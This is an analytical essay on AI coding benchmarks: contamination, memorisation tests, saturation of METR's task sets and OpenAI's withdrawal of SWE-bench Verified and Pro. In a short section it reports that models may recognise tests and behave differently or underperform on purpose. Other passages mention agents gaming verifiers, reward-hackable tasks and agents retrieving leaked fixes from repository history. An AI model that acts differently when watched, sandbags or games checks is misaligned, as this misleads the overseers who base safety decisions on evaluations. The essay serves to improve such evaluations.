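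Senior SWE-Bench uses short requests written at a senior engineer's level. These leave instructions incomplete, as they often are in real work, while still allowing solutions to be checked by running tests. However, different solutions need different tests. When a validation agent adapts its scripts to each submission, two models are no longer tested in exactly the same way, and a gap of a few points between them could come from the scripts.

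Private company code offers typical work that models are less likely to have seen, and some of SWE-bench Pro's tasks use it. But outsiders can't read that code, so they can't audit those tasks and have to trust the builder's grading. OpenAI audited only the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and judged more than a quarter of them broken.

A company can go further and measure the effect on its customers. Replit uses ViBench alongside online A/B tests, in which randomly chosen customers get a changed version of its agent and the rest keep the old one. These tests cover all five kinds of realism because the customers, their projects and their complaints are real. But customers never repeat the same week of work, so the results can't show which of two models from different companies is better, and they may not show why a change helped. A benchmark can do both, which is a good reason to use one alongside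 A/B tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Realism can also affect how a model behaves. A model may recognise a test from an invented company name, unusually complete instructions or a folder of grading scripts, and act differently than it would on real work. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon discusses this as evaluation awareness, together with deliberate underperformance.

In a coding benchmark, a model that suspects a test might be more careful than usual about deleting files, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also focus on satisfying the verifier, which would make cheating look more common than it is in ordinary use. Builders can check for these effects by removing the most obvious signs of a test, rerunning the task and comparing the transcripts. They can't remove every sign, since a container with no colleagues and no history is itself an unusual work environment.

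### Are AI-written tasks tidier?

Models tend to write complete, orderly instructions, so AI-written tasks may well be tidier than human-written ones. But automatic grading also pushes people to write tidy tasks, and the human-written tasks that Kwa and colleagues scored were far from messy.

Researchers could measure the difference by asking people and models to write tasks from the same brief, with the same grading rules, and having raters score the tasks on METR's 16 factors without knowing who wrote which. Repeating this without requiring automatic grading would show how much that requirement contributes to the tasks' tidiness. If the AI-written tasks were still tidier, builders would have a reason to have people write the instructions even where AI writes everything else.

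## How do solutions leak into models, and does AI-written material help?

A benchmark score is also misleading if the model has already seen the answers. This contamination can happen during training or during the test, and it was one of OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. Using AI to write new tasks helps less than one might expect. The new tasks have no published solutions, but AI often bases them on public code that models have already seen.

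### How answers reach a model

The hardest leak to prevent comes from the original code in the training data. Developers train coding models on recent copies of public repositories, which include most of the fixes the projects have accepted. A model can therefore be trained on the answer to a SWE-bench task without being trained on SWE-bench itself. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared six bug-fixing benchmarks with The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. The collection held more than 85% of the benchmarks' repositories and about 70% of their fixes.

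Builders also publish tasks and reference solutions, and other documents can reveal answers. In a task based on Django, a framework for building websites, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the instructions don't mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2 recalled while working on the task that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review in which 32.67% of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments contained the solution.

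An agent can also find the answer in its container, as Claude models did in SWE-bench Pro. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the project's history for issue 56 and read the original fix. A developer would reasonably do the same, so the fault is the benchmark's. SWE-bench Multilingual's container builders had removed later history from the Python projects but not from the others. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that when the rest was removed, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.0. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that leaked history raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by up to 6.9%.

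Removing the history isn't enough if the agent can search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak: a search result that names the benchmark, a page that contains the question, and a page that gives the answer. The study covers research agents, but a coding agent that finds the original pull request has likewise found a page that gives the answer. Blocking GitHub may not be enough either. Snorkel AI blocks it but lets agents install Python packages, so an agent could install a later release of the project, unpack it and copy the fix.

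The last route is training on near-copies of a benchmark's tasks. For example, a developer might take the Django code from a benchmark task, rename a few functions and train a model to make almost the same fix. A filter that looks for the benchmark's exact text would miss this. The boundary between this and ordinary practice is unclear, but a model trained on a renamed copy of the benchmark's compiler mostly learns that task's solution rather than the skill it would learn from practising on many compilers.

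### Asking a model what it remembers

A direct way to detect leakage is to ask a model for something it could hardly work out. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models an issue's text and the project's name, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. In a second test, they gave models the faulty file with the relevant functions removed, asked for the missing code, and measured how many of the five-token sequences in each model's answer also appeared in the real fix.

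| Source of the tasks | Right file named by o3 | Claude Opus 4's overlap with the real fix |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 13.9% |

The 55% comes from the paper's chart, although its abstract gives 53% as the highest result for outside projects. Naming the right file doesn't prove that a model has seen the fix, because anyone who knows Django well can often guess the file. The drop between older and newer issues from the same projects is better evidence. When Liang and colleagues kept only issues that didn't mention a file, o3's score still dropped from 70% on SWE-bench Verified to 50% on the newer issues. The newer issues might still be harder to match to the right file.

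Liang and colleagues also gave models the lines just before each fix and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one section of the fix word for word in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, then 15 turns to draw out details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A judge rated how much each answer revealed, and a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in the strongest cases. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced Django's corrected rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. OpenAI chose these examples because they were striking, so they prove that models were exposed to the tasks but don't show how common this is.

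Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, studied all of SWE-bench Verified. Human experts revealed each issue to a model a little at a time and checked whether it supplied details they had not yet given. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled part of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence, because the 65% figure includes cases where a model only named the right files or functions.

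Evaluators can also check finished solutions for signs of memorization. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little overlap between agents' passing solutions and the original changes, which makes verbatim copying unlikely. But an agent may remember how a fix works and write it in its own way. *Cross-Context Verification* repeats a task in separate sessions, on the theory that a model will give the same answer each time if it remembers the solution. However, a simple bug may have only one natural fix, so a model could also repeat its answer after working it out from scratch each time.

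### How much does leakage raise scores?

A model that has seen a fix might have solved the task without it, so evidence that it saw the fix doesn't show how much its score is inflated. Wu and colleagues tried to estimate the inflation by removing the exposed tasks. They first tested whether a model could complete rare words in code that recurs within a project, which suggests that it trained on that project. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cut-off. They counted a task as contaminated if both tests were positive.

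Removing these tasks from SWE-bench Verified lowered the ten best submissions' success rates by more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours, and by less than 10% on tasks of up to an hour. These are relative reductions, so a 20% reduction would take a success rate of 50% down to 40%. Across all tasks, the reduction shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for models from 2025.

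The larger effect on longer tasks could mean that models rely more on memory when the work is hard, but it could also reflect which tasks passed the filter. Nearly all the models had training cut-offs in 2024 or later, and most of the fixes were older than that, so the remaining tasks were largely ones whose fixes developers had since removed or rewritten beyond recognition. Code that needs rewriting may be harder to fix in the first place, which would also lower the scores. The effect's decline over time could mean that newer models generalise better, or only that they solve most tasks of either kind.

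Chen and colleagues kept the tasks but changed how the code looked. Their system rewrites the issue, renames files and functions, reorders code within files, and rewrites some of the code near the fix without changing what it does. For example, it could rename Django's QuerySet, which represents a database query, to LedgerSuite. When the agent runs a command, the system translates the names back, so the original tests still work.

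With all the changes applied, scores on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1 and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The agents spent most of the extra effort finding the right code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

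Not all of this loss comes from memorised answers. A developer who knows Django would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it, and "LedgerSuite" is a misleading name for a database query. Chen and colleagues tested whether the changes make tasks harder in themselves, using 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% with or without the changes.

That check is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.4-mini solved only about 19 of the 110 tasks. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, and chance could hide a change that small. The agent also used 22% more input tokens on the altered versions of these new tasks, so the renaming adds some work even when the model can't remember the answer.

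### Preparing to catch leaks

Builders can also prepare for leaks before they release a benchmark by putting a canary string, a unique random marker, in every file. Model developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and if a model can complete the string, evaluators know it was trained on the files. OpenAI advises developers to filter out documents with these strings and builders to protect published data with a password. But the original repository doesn't contain the string, and filtering misses a solution that someone copies into a blog post without it.

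Another method is to compare public tasks with private ones. Snorkel AI divided Senior SWE-Bench into 50 public and 50 private tasks, chosen so that current models score about the same on both halves. If a later model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen some of those tasks or close copies. With so few tasks, this comparison can detect only large leaks. For a model that solves about a third of the tasks, the gap would have to exceed roughly 18 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

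### MirrorCode's memorisation screen

In MirrorCode, agents rebuild open-source programs whose code is on the internet, so the models have probably seen the entire answer. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that the screen cleared and failed to rebuild some that it flagged.

If agents succeeded mainly by recalling the original code, one would expect them to succeed on flagged programs and fail on cleared ones. Their success on cleared programs suggests that they don't need the kind of memory the screen can detect, and their failure on flagged programs shows that such memory isn't enough.

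Memory could still have helped. A model might remember how a program is organised without being able to reproduce its text, and a screen could miss this. That knowledge would be useful even when the agent has to write the new version in Ada. Program size may also distort the comparison. If large, well-known programs are both easier to recall and harder to rebuild, agents could fail on flagged programs even though memory had helped them get further.

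Epoch AI draws a similarly limited conclusion, that memorisation may contribute to the results but doesn't seem to dominate them. It expects the same abilities to carry over to unfamiliar code. A stronger test would compare flagged and cleared programs of similar difficulty, or have agents rebuild a program written after their training cut-off.

Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 targets private, which prevents developers from training on those tasks. The original code can still end up in training data if it is already public.

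### What changes when AI writes the task

The main advantage of AI authorship is that builders can replace leaked tasks cheaply. *MPC-Patch-Bench* (2026) contains 205 tasks on software that lets several parties compute a result without revealing their data to one another. People and AI together produced 163 of them, with instructions and tests that don't appear word for word in any public repository. *MPC-Patch-Bench* acknowledges that no benchmark can fully escape contamination, but argues that a cheap method for making new tasks limits the problem.

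New instructions and tests don't help much if the underlying program is old. In a SWE-smith task, for example, the bug is new, but the fix is the project's original code, which was already online. Rewording the instructions does little to hide a familiar program. When Chen and colleagues changed only the wording of the issues, scores fell by zero to two points, compared with 6.0 to 7.4 points when they only renamed files and functions.

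*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a program's original code agents reproduce when asked to rebuild it. The benchmark has 186 tasks, each based on a public repository. Software engineers had a language model draft new tests and a specification, then reviewed and corrected them. The agent being tested gets only the specification and an empty folder, with no internet access, so any long passages it shares with the original program probably come from memory.

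The researchers measured what share of the 12-token sequences in each agent's code also appeared in the original. The share was above half on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, 25 for Claude Opus 5 and 24 for Claude Opus 4.8. The highest overlap was 98%. Eight of the 13 models, including all three GPT models, did not reach half on any task.

This recall brought little measurable benefit. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.6 points lower on the tasks with high overlap than on the other tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 9.6 points higher and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points higher. With only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks per model, the standard error of each difference is roughly 10 points, so the data can't rule out a moderate advantage. Recalled code may fail because the new tests check what the specification requires, which isn't always what the original authors emphasised.

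The same results suggest a risk in using AI to write tasks. If someone asks one of these models to invent a small database as a reference solution, it might largely reproduce an existing one, making the task less original than it appears. This is still a conjecture, because Ding and colleagues tested how models solve tasks, not how they write them. A builder can check for this by comparing the draft with public code before using it.

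Using AI to write a task may also leak it to the company whose model wrote it, since the text passes through that company's servers. There appears to be no published evidence that a benchmark has leaked this way, and the risk depends largely on whether the company trains on customers' data. Evaluators face some of this risk anyway, because they have to send the instructions to a model to test it, but an AI author usually sees the hidden tests and the reference solution too. A builder who is worried about this can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

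Whether models do better on tasks written by a related model is also unproven. If they do, either a familiar style or leaked text could be the cause. To tell which, a builder could have the same model write one set of tasks on the servers of the company that makes it and another on private computers. If later models from that company did better only on the first set, a leak would be the more likely explanation.

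AI authorship also makes near-copies cheaper. A pipeline that can replace a leaked benchmark for a few cents per task can just as easily produce thousands of similar training tasks. New tasks therefore stay novel for less time, particularly if the builder publishes the pipeline.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | Openness | Comparability | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Outsiders can't audit them | Good, as long as the set stays the same | Secure storage and control over every run |
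| Tasks written from scratch | Builders can publish them, but they then begin to leak | Good at first | High, because experts have to invent and check the work |
| Continual renewal | Builders can publish old tasks once they retire them | Poor, because each edition has different tasks | Repeated construction and review |
| Altered copies | Builders can publish the method and the original tasks | Fairly good, though the changes add some difficulty | Largely automatic, but runs cost more |

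In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) show how much work it can take to create original tasks. They collected 958 university computing assignments and 50 pieces of real research and engineering work rather than taking tasks directly from GitHub. They had an agent attempt these, removed the ones that were easy for it and kept 20, which take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. They also changed the names and background stories in the assignments to make existing answers harder to find. An agent may still recognise a standard exercise, such as building part of an operating system, under a different story.

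Renewal is the defence that benefits most from AI, because the builder has to construct new tasks for every edition. Its weakness is that a lower score on new tasks can come from less leakage or greater difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of the 110 newer tasks, and nobody can tell from those two scores how much each cause contributed. Evaluators can reduce the problem by running older models on each new edition. If a model that couldn't have seen either set also does much worse on the new one, the new tasks are probably harder.

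Altered copies avoid that problem because the underlying work stays the same, but they make every run more expensive. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents read between 2.4 and 3.6 times as many tokens when all the changes were applied. That is affordable for a short bug fix, but if the same multiple applied to a MirrorCode attempt that costs $2,600, the altered version would cost between about $6,200 and $9,400.

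## How quickly do tasks go out of date, and can builders keep up?

A benchmark can go out of date even if nobody leaks its answers, because models get better at its tasks. METR enlarged its task set at the end of January 2026 to keep pace with newer models. In its progress report for December to February, METR already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

### How saturation shows itself

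One sign of saturation that builders can spot before scores stop rising is a shortage of tasks that the best model can't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. That left five unsolved tasks and ten that a stronger model could solve more often.

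Another sign is a tie among the leaders. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) sorted the top agents on several leaderboards into tiers. They went down each ranking and started a new tier whenever an agent did significantly worse than the top agent in the current tier. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified's official leaderboard spanned 19.2 percentage points and three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier.

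These ten agents still had room to improve, since together they solved 91% of the tasks, more than any one solved alone. (The official leaderboard evidently omits results like the 95.0% listed for Claude Fable 5.) But the gaps between agents ranked next to each other, typically 0.2 to 0.4 points, were smaller than the errors in the tests. Strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, and this rate varied by about two points between agents.

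Correcting the verdicts reduced the top tier among the 30 leading agents from 23 agents to five, so better tests can restore some of a benchmark's ability to distinguish models. But the corrections did not produce a reliable ranking of individual agents. They reversed the order of eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many.

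### METR's successive task sets

Time horizons have no upper limit, so for METR saturation shows up mainly as wide error ranges. METR has changed its tasks twice since it introduced the measure:

| Date | Tasks | Best horizon around that time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170, of which 14 take people eight hours or more | About 1 hour |
| January 2026 | 228, of which 31 take eight hours or more | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
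| November 2026 | A new, harder set | Up to 27 hours |

For the January set, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise, but only briefly:

| Model, on the January set | Estimated horizon | 95% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
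|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Its range was proportionally even wider than Claude Opus 4.5's range on the original tasks.

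The range widens because an agent's failures set the upper limit on its estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few long tasks that a horizon of 50 or 60 hours was still compatible with its results. The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace METR now reports, so a reader of the chart could not tell whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

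On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The harder tasks followed in November. Kinniment and colleagues used them to measure public models and found horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The new readings do not follow smoothly from the old ones. If the best horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. The 12-hour estimate may have been too high, which its error range easily allows, or the new tasks may give shorter horizons for the same model. Progress may also have been uneven. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, then raised the forecast to more than 100 hours after seeing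 the result for Claude Opus 4.6. The November figure is much closer to the first forecast.

### How long would a new set last?

A task set stops being useful for the strongest models when their horizon reaches the longest horizon that it can measure. If C is that ceiling, h is the best current horizon and horizons double every 3.6 months, then

$$\text{months left} = 3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{h}\right)$$

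A ceiling of 200 hours is 7.4 times the current horizon of 27 hours, so the horizon would reach it after 2.9 doublings, or about 10 months. If the set takes six months to build, about four of those months remain when it comes out.

| Ceiling | Months left if the set existed today | Months left after a six-month build |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 3.2 | None |
| 100 hours | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 hours | 10.4 | 4.4 |
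| 400 hours | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 22.4 | 16.4 |

Doubling the ceiling adds 3.6 months before the set saturates, whether the builder goes from 50 hours to 100 or from 1,000 to 2,000, but the second step costs far more. A builder who starts a six-month project today needs a ceiling above 86 hours for the set to be unsaturated at release.

The calculation assumes that the recent pace continues. A rise from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is a doubling every 4.2 months, and at that pace the 200-hour set would last 12 months instead of 10. The calculation also assumes that an hour means the same thing on both sets of tasks, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that the last assumption failed for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and nobody has tested it on tasks of several weeks.

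The ceiling is also lower than the length of the longest task. METR's January set had tasks of about 30 hours, but its measurements became unreliable above 16 hours. If a set whose longest tasks take 200 hours became unreliable at the same fraction of that length, its ceiling would be about 107 hours. The set would go out of date seven months from today, one month after the end of a six-month build that started today.

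Cotra gives another reason to expect task sets to go out of date quickly. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the last, but they can split a month-long project and nearly always should split a year-long one. Many large software projects may therefore be bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. The time horizon would then rise quickly through the hundreds of hours, and a task set with a 2,000-hour ceiling would last far less than 22 months.

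Cotra doubts this would fully work, since breaking a six-month project into pieces that need no shared understanding might itself take two months. But the idea still weakens the case for measuring very long tasks by one person's hours. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring them instead by the calendar time a large team would need, which stays short for work that splits easily.

Other benchmarks have gone out of date just as quickly. Agents had solved many of MirrorCode's early tasks before Epoch AI released the benchmark. *Partial Routing* reports that one family of models rose from 3% to 53% on ViBench 2.0 over three releases, which multiplied the odds of success by about 36. Another increase of that size in the odds would take the score to 98%.

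### OpenAI's two withdrawals

A stalled or very high score can come from flawed tests or contamination as well as from real progress. OpenAI had to distinguish between these causes twice in 2026.

The benchmark in the first case was partly OpenAI's own. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked, because some of the original tasks were impossible. OpenAI wanted a reliable test for its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous. Doing software engineering without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy, so a faulty benchmark could distort a safety decision as well as a leaderboard.

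On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured the coding ability of the strongest models (Chinese edition, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力*, 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions.

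Those faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark. An agent that failed all of them but solved every other task would score at most about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was already near the limit for an agent with no inside knowledge.

Contamination, OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark, raised scores, because a model that remembers a fix can pass a test that nobody could pass from the instructions alone. Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, so even if all its failures were on faulty tasks, it must have passed other faulty tasks that make up at least 11% of the benchmark. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the tests checked for, or some of the tests may reject only some correct solutions. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

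Models also made real progress in roughly the six months when the SWE-bench Verified record rose by only six points. Between August 2025 and February 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for the best model went from 3 hours 34 minutes (GPT-5) to about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6). Even the bottom of the range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above the estimate for GPT-5. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so leaked answers are unlikely to account for much of the increase.

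OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on LessWrong one day later, disputed that recommendation. In the discussion there, an independent auditor of the full benchmark judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tests required class names exactly as the original developer had written them. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

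In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation after about five months. Flawed tasks were the main reason this time, but contamination also contributed because some containers included the developers' later fixes. OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases and shift research priorities.

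Models had improved on SWE-bench Pro, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 80.3% by June, but about 30% of the tasks were broken, so nobody could say how much of that score was earned. Builders need to know why a benchmark has gone out of date, because each cause calls for different work. If tasks are faulty but still hard, builders only have to fix the tests and regrade old submissions. Leaked tasks need replacing with new ones of similar difficulty. Only real progress calls for harder tasks, which are the most expensive to make.

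### Replacing tasks changes the measurement

When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That raised the estimated yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

METR re-ran 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. Although the models had not changed, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made the trend from older to newer models steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better overall but accepts that the set measures a slightly different quantity.

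The choice of tasks can affect the trend more than errors in their human times do. When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Changing the tasks changed it by 21%. The new doubling time is still within the original confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but that is weak reassurance, because the interval reflects what might happen with entirely different tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

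Readers can easily mistake such a shift for a change in AI progress. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post about the January release, treated the faster estimate as the most important result. It put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months. The November figure supports that estimate and shows no sign yet of the slowdown, but it comes from yet another set of tasks.

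Companies' own reports have the same weakness. Dong and colleagues examined 57 documents in which seven AI companies introduced their flagship models. In a typical document, only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the company's previous flagship, meaning they used the same benchmark, version, subset and scaffold.

A builder can link an old task set to a new one by running some of the same agents on both. Dong and colleagues tested this by dividing a benchmark into an older half and a newer, harder half. With only three reference agents, they could convert scores between the halves with an accuracy within 1 to 3 points of what re-running every old model would have given. The builder has to run the shared agents promptly because companies withdraw old models. METR couldn't include some earlier models in its January comparison because they were no longer available.

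### Tasks that can grow

Builders can avoid starting again by choosing a kind of task whose size they can increase, as MirrorCode's builders did. When Adamczewski discussed the project with Epoch AI, agents could fairly reliably rebuild all but the largest programs. They had not finished the hardest, such as Pkl, a programming language that Apple released in 2024, which has roughly 100,000 lines of code. Attempts used hundreds of millions of tokens, sometimes up to a billion. His best guess was that agents would manage programs of that size with more tokens.

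Programs can be much larger than Pkl. One with 10 million lines is 100 times as large, or 6.6 doublings. If human time rose in proportion to code, and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would take about two years to grow from Pkl to a program of that size. Both conditions are doubtful, because a large program may be mostly small, separate features.

Run length is a more immediate limit. One attempt at one of the larger MirrorCode programs took 19 days and cost $2,600. If both figures rose in proportion to size, a program 100 times as large would take about five years and cost $260,000, and the model would be obsolete long before the run ended. Agents working in parallel could shorten the run, but the test would then partly measure how well they divide up the work.

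A scalable family of tasks is also limited to one kind of question. Adamczewski cares less about how long MirrorCode takes to saturate than about whether an agent can build any program that people specify precisely. If agents can do this whatever the program's size, adding larger programs will show nothing new, and builders will need a different kind of task.

### Scores without a pass mark

Some benchmarks saturate because of how they score the work. An agent that speeds up a program thirtyfold passes the cuda_backtesting task, and an agent that speeds it up a hundredfold gets the same pass. Dong and colleagues argue that builders should keep such differences, and propose a score that continues past the reference solution:

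$$s = G \times \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

G is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. J is the quantity the task measures, such as speed. J_base is its value at a chosen starting point, and J_ref its value for the reference solution. For cuda_backtesting, the original program has a speed of 1 and the target is 30:

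| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrong output at any speed | 0 |
| 10 times as fast | 0.68 |
| 30 times as fast | 1 |
| 60 times as fast | 1.20 |
| 900 times as fast | 2 |

The logarithm gives equal credit for equal multiples of speed, whatever units the builder uses. Without it, a few tasks with enormous values would dominate the average. In the researchers' data, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of a linear score and 11% of the logarithmic one. The cap of 3 prevents a similar distortion on tasks where the reference barely improves on the starting point.

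The researchers tested the idea on ALE-Bench, which consists of 40 programming contests with no perfect answer. Its official score separates the ten best models into three tiers. When they converted each result to a pass or fail against the median human contestant, all ten models tied, even though nearly half of the runs had beaten that contestant. The proposed score recovered the three tiers, but partial credit capped at the human level did not, because the best models differed mainly in how far they exceeded it.

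When the researchers raised the pass mark so that agents had to match each contest's winner, the newer leaders separated into two tiers, but 89% of the models from before 2026 scored zero on every task. A lower mark, chosen to separate those older models, left the newer leaders tied. Each pass mark separates models only within a narrow range of ability, so builders who rely on one have to keep changing it.

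Dong and colleagues also re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests already calculated a quantity and then discarded it. Reporting that quantity took one or two extra lines of code per task. Three models had tied on passes. In a portfolio-optimisation task that all three always passed, the median program from Claude Opus 5 was 10.9 times as fast as the reference solution, while those from the other two were 1.3 times as fast. The overall ranking was less convincing, because each model had only three attempts per task and the result was borderline for the only pair of models newly separated.

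This remedy suits tasks with a natural quantity to improve. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks have one, and the researchers found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug is either fixed or not. The remedy wouldn't help METR much, because only 3.7% of the runs in its data beat the reference. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the continuous score separated the leaders slightly less well than medals did. The strongest evidence comes from ALE-Bench alone, and many of its models' release dates are estimates.

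For tasks with no such quantity, evaluators can still report resource use alongside success. Among six tied leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the highest median token count was 7.3 times the lowest. A customer may care more about that difference than about a one-point difference in score, although token use partly reflects how wordy a model is.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) is an example of a benchmark built without a pass mark. An agent receives something that already works, improves it within a time limit, and decides for itself when to stop. Its score is 0% at the starting point and 100% at an estimated ceiling:

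$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

Here r is the agent's result, b the starting point and c the ceiling. Some ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle. Others are engineering estimates of how fast a graphics chip could run the program, or the best known result plus a margin. Builders will need to monitor the estimated ceilings, because if one is set too low, every agent that beats it will score 100% and they will tie again.

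### Smaller and faster releases

Burnham suggests that builders release a few tasks from the hard end of the planned range as a trial. If agents solve them, the builder has lost weeks instead of months and can change the plan. Adamczewski would like builders to develop benchmarks more like open-source software, with continual improvements, and less like academic papers, which appear only after months of private work.

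A trial can be useful with only a few tasks. If an agent fails all of ten representative tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks is probably below 26%. That estimate is precise enough to justify making more tasks, but far too imprecise for ranking models. Publishing the trial tasks would start to leak them, so a builder may prefer to publish only the results.

Faster building helps for the same reason. If AI cut a six-month project to three months, which matches the builders' guess that it doubles their speed, a task set with a 200-hour ceiling would stay useful for about seven months after release instead of four. The minimum ceiling needed to avoid saturation at release would fall from 86 hours to 48.

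AI helps builders update a task set least when each new edition needs new ideas. This help may also not last, because the improvements that make models better at building tasks also make them better at solving tasks. Builders stay ahead only if the time they need to make an edition shrinks at least as fast as the time models need to master it.

### Can benchmarks last?

Pessimists argue that each new edition of a benchmark costs more than the last and stays useful for less time. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics in 2024 were shocked that GPQA cost about $100,000. The post estimates that two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of creating the tasks.

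The $1 million figure is on the high side. At $100 an hour, 3,200 hours cost $320,000, or $640,000 if half of the attempts fail. Specialists' rates and the work of recruiting them could explain the difference. But even at the lower figure, the money would buy tasks that soon go out of date. With the best horizon at 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, within a month agents would be solving half of the 32-hour tasks.

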